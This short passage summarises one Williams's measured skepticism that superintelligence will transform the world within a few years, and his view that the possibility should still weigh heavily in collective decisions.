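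Williams is skeptical that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, because such extraordinary changes rarely happen. But he finds none of the arguments for doubt conclusive, and he thinks the chance of such a transformation should weigh heavily in collective decisions.
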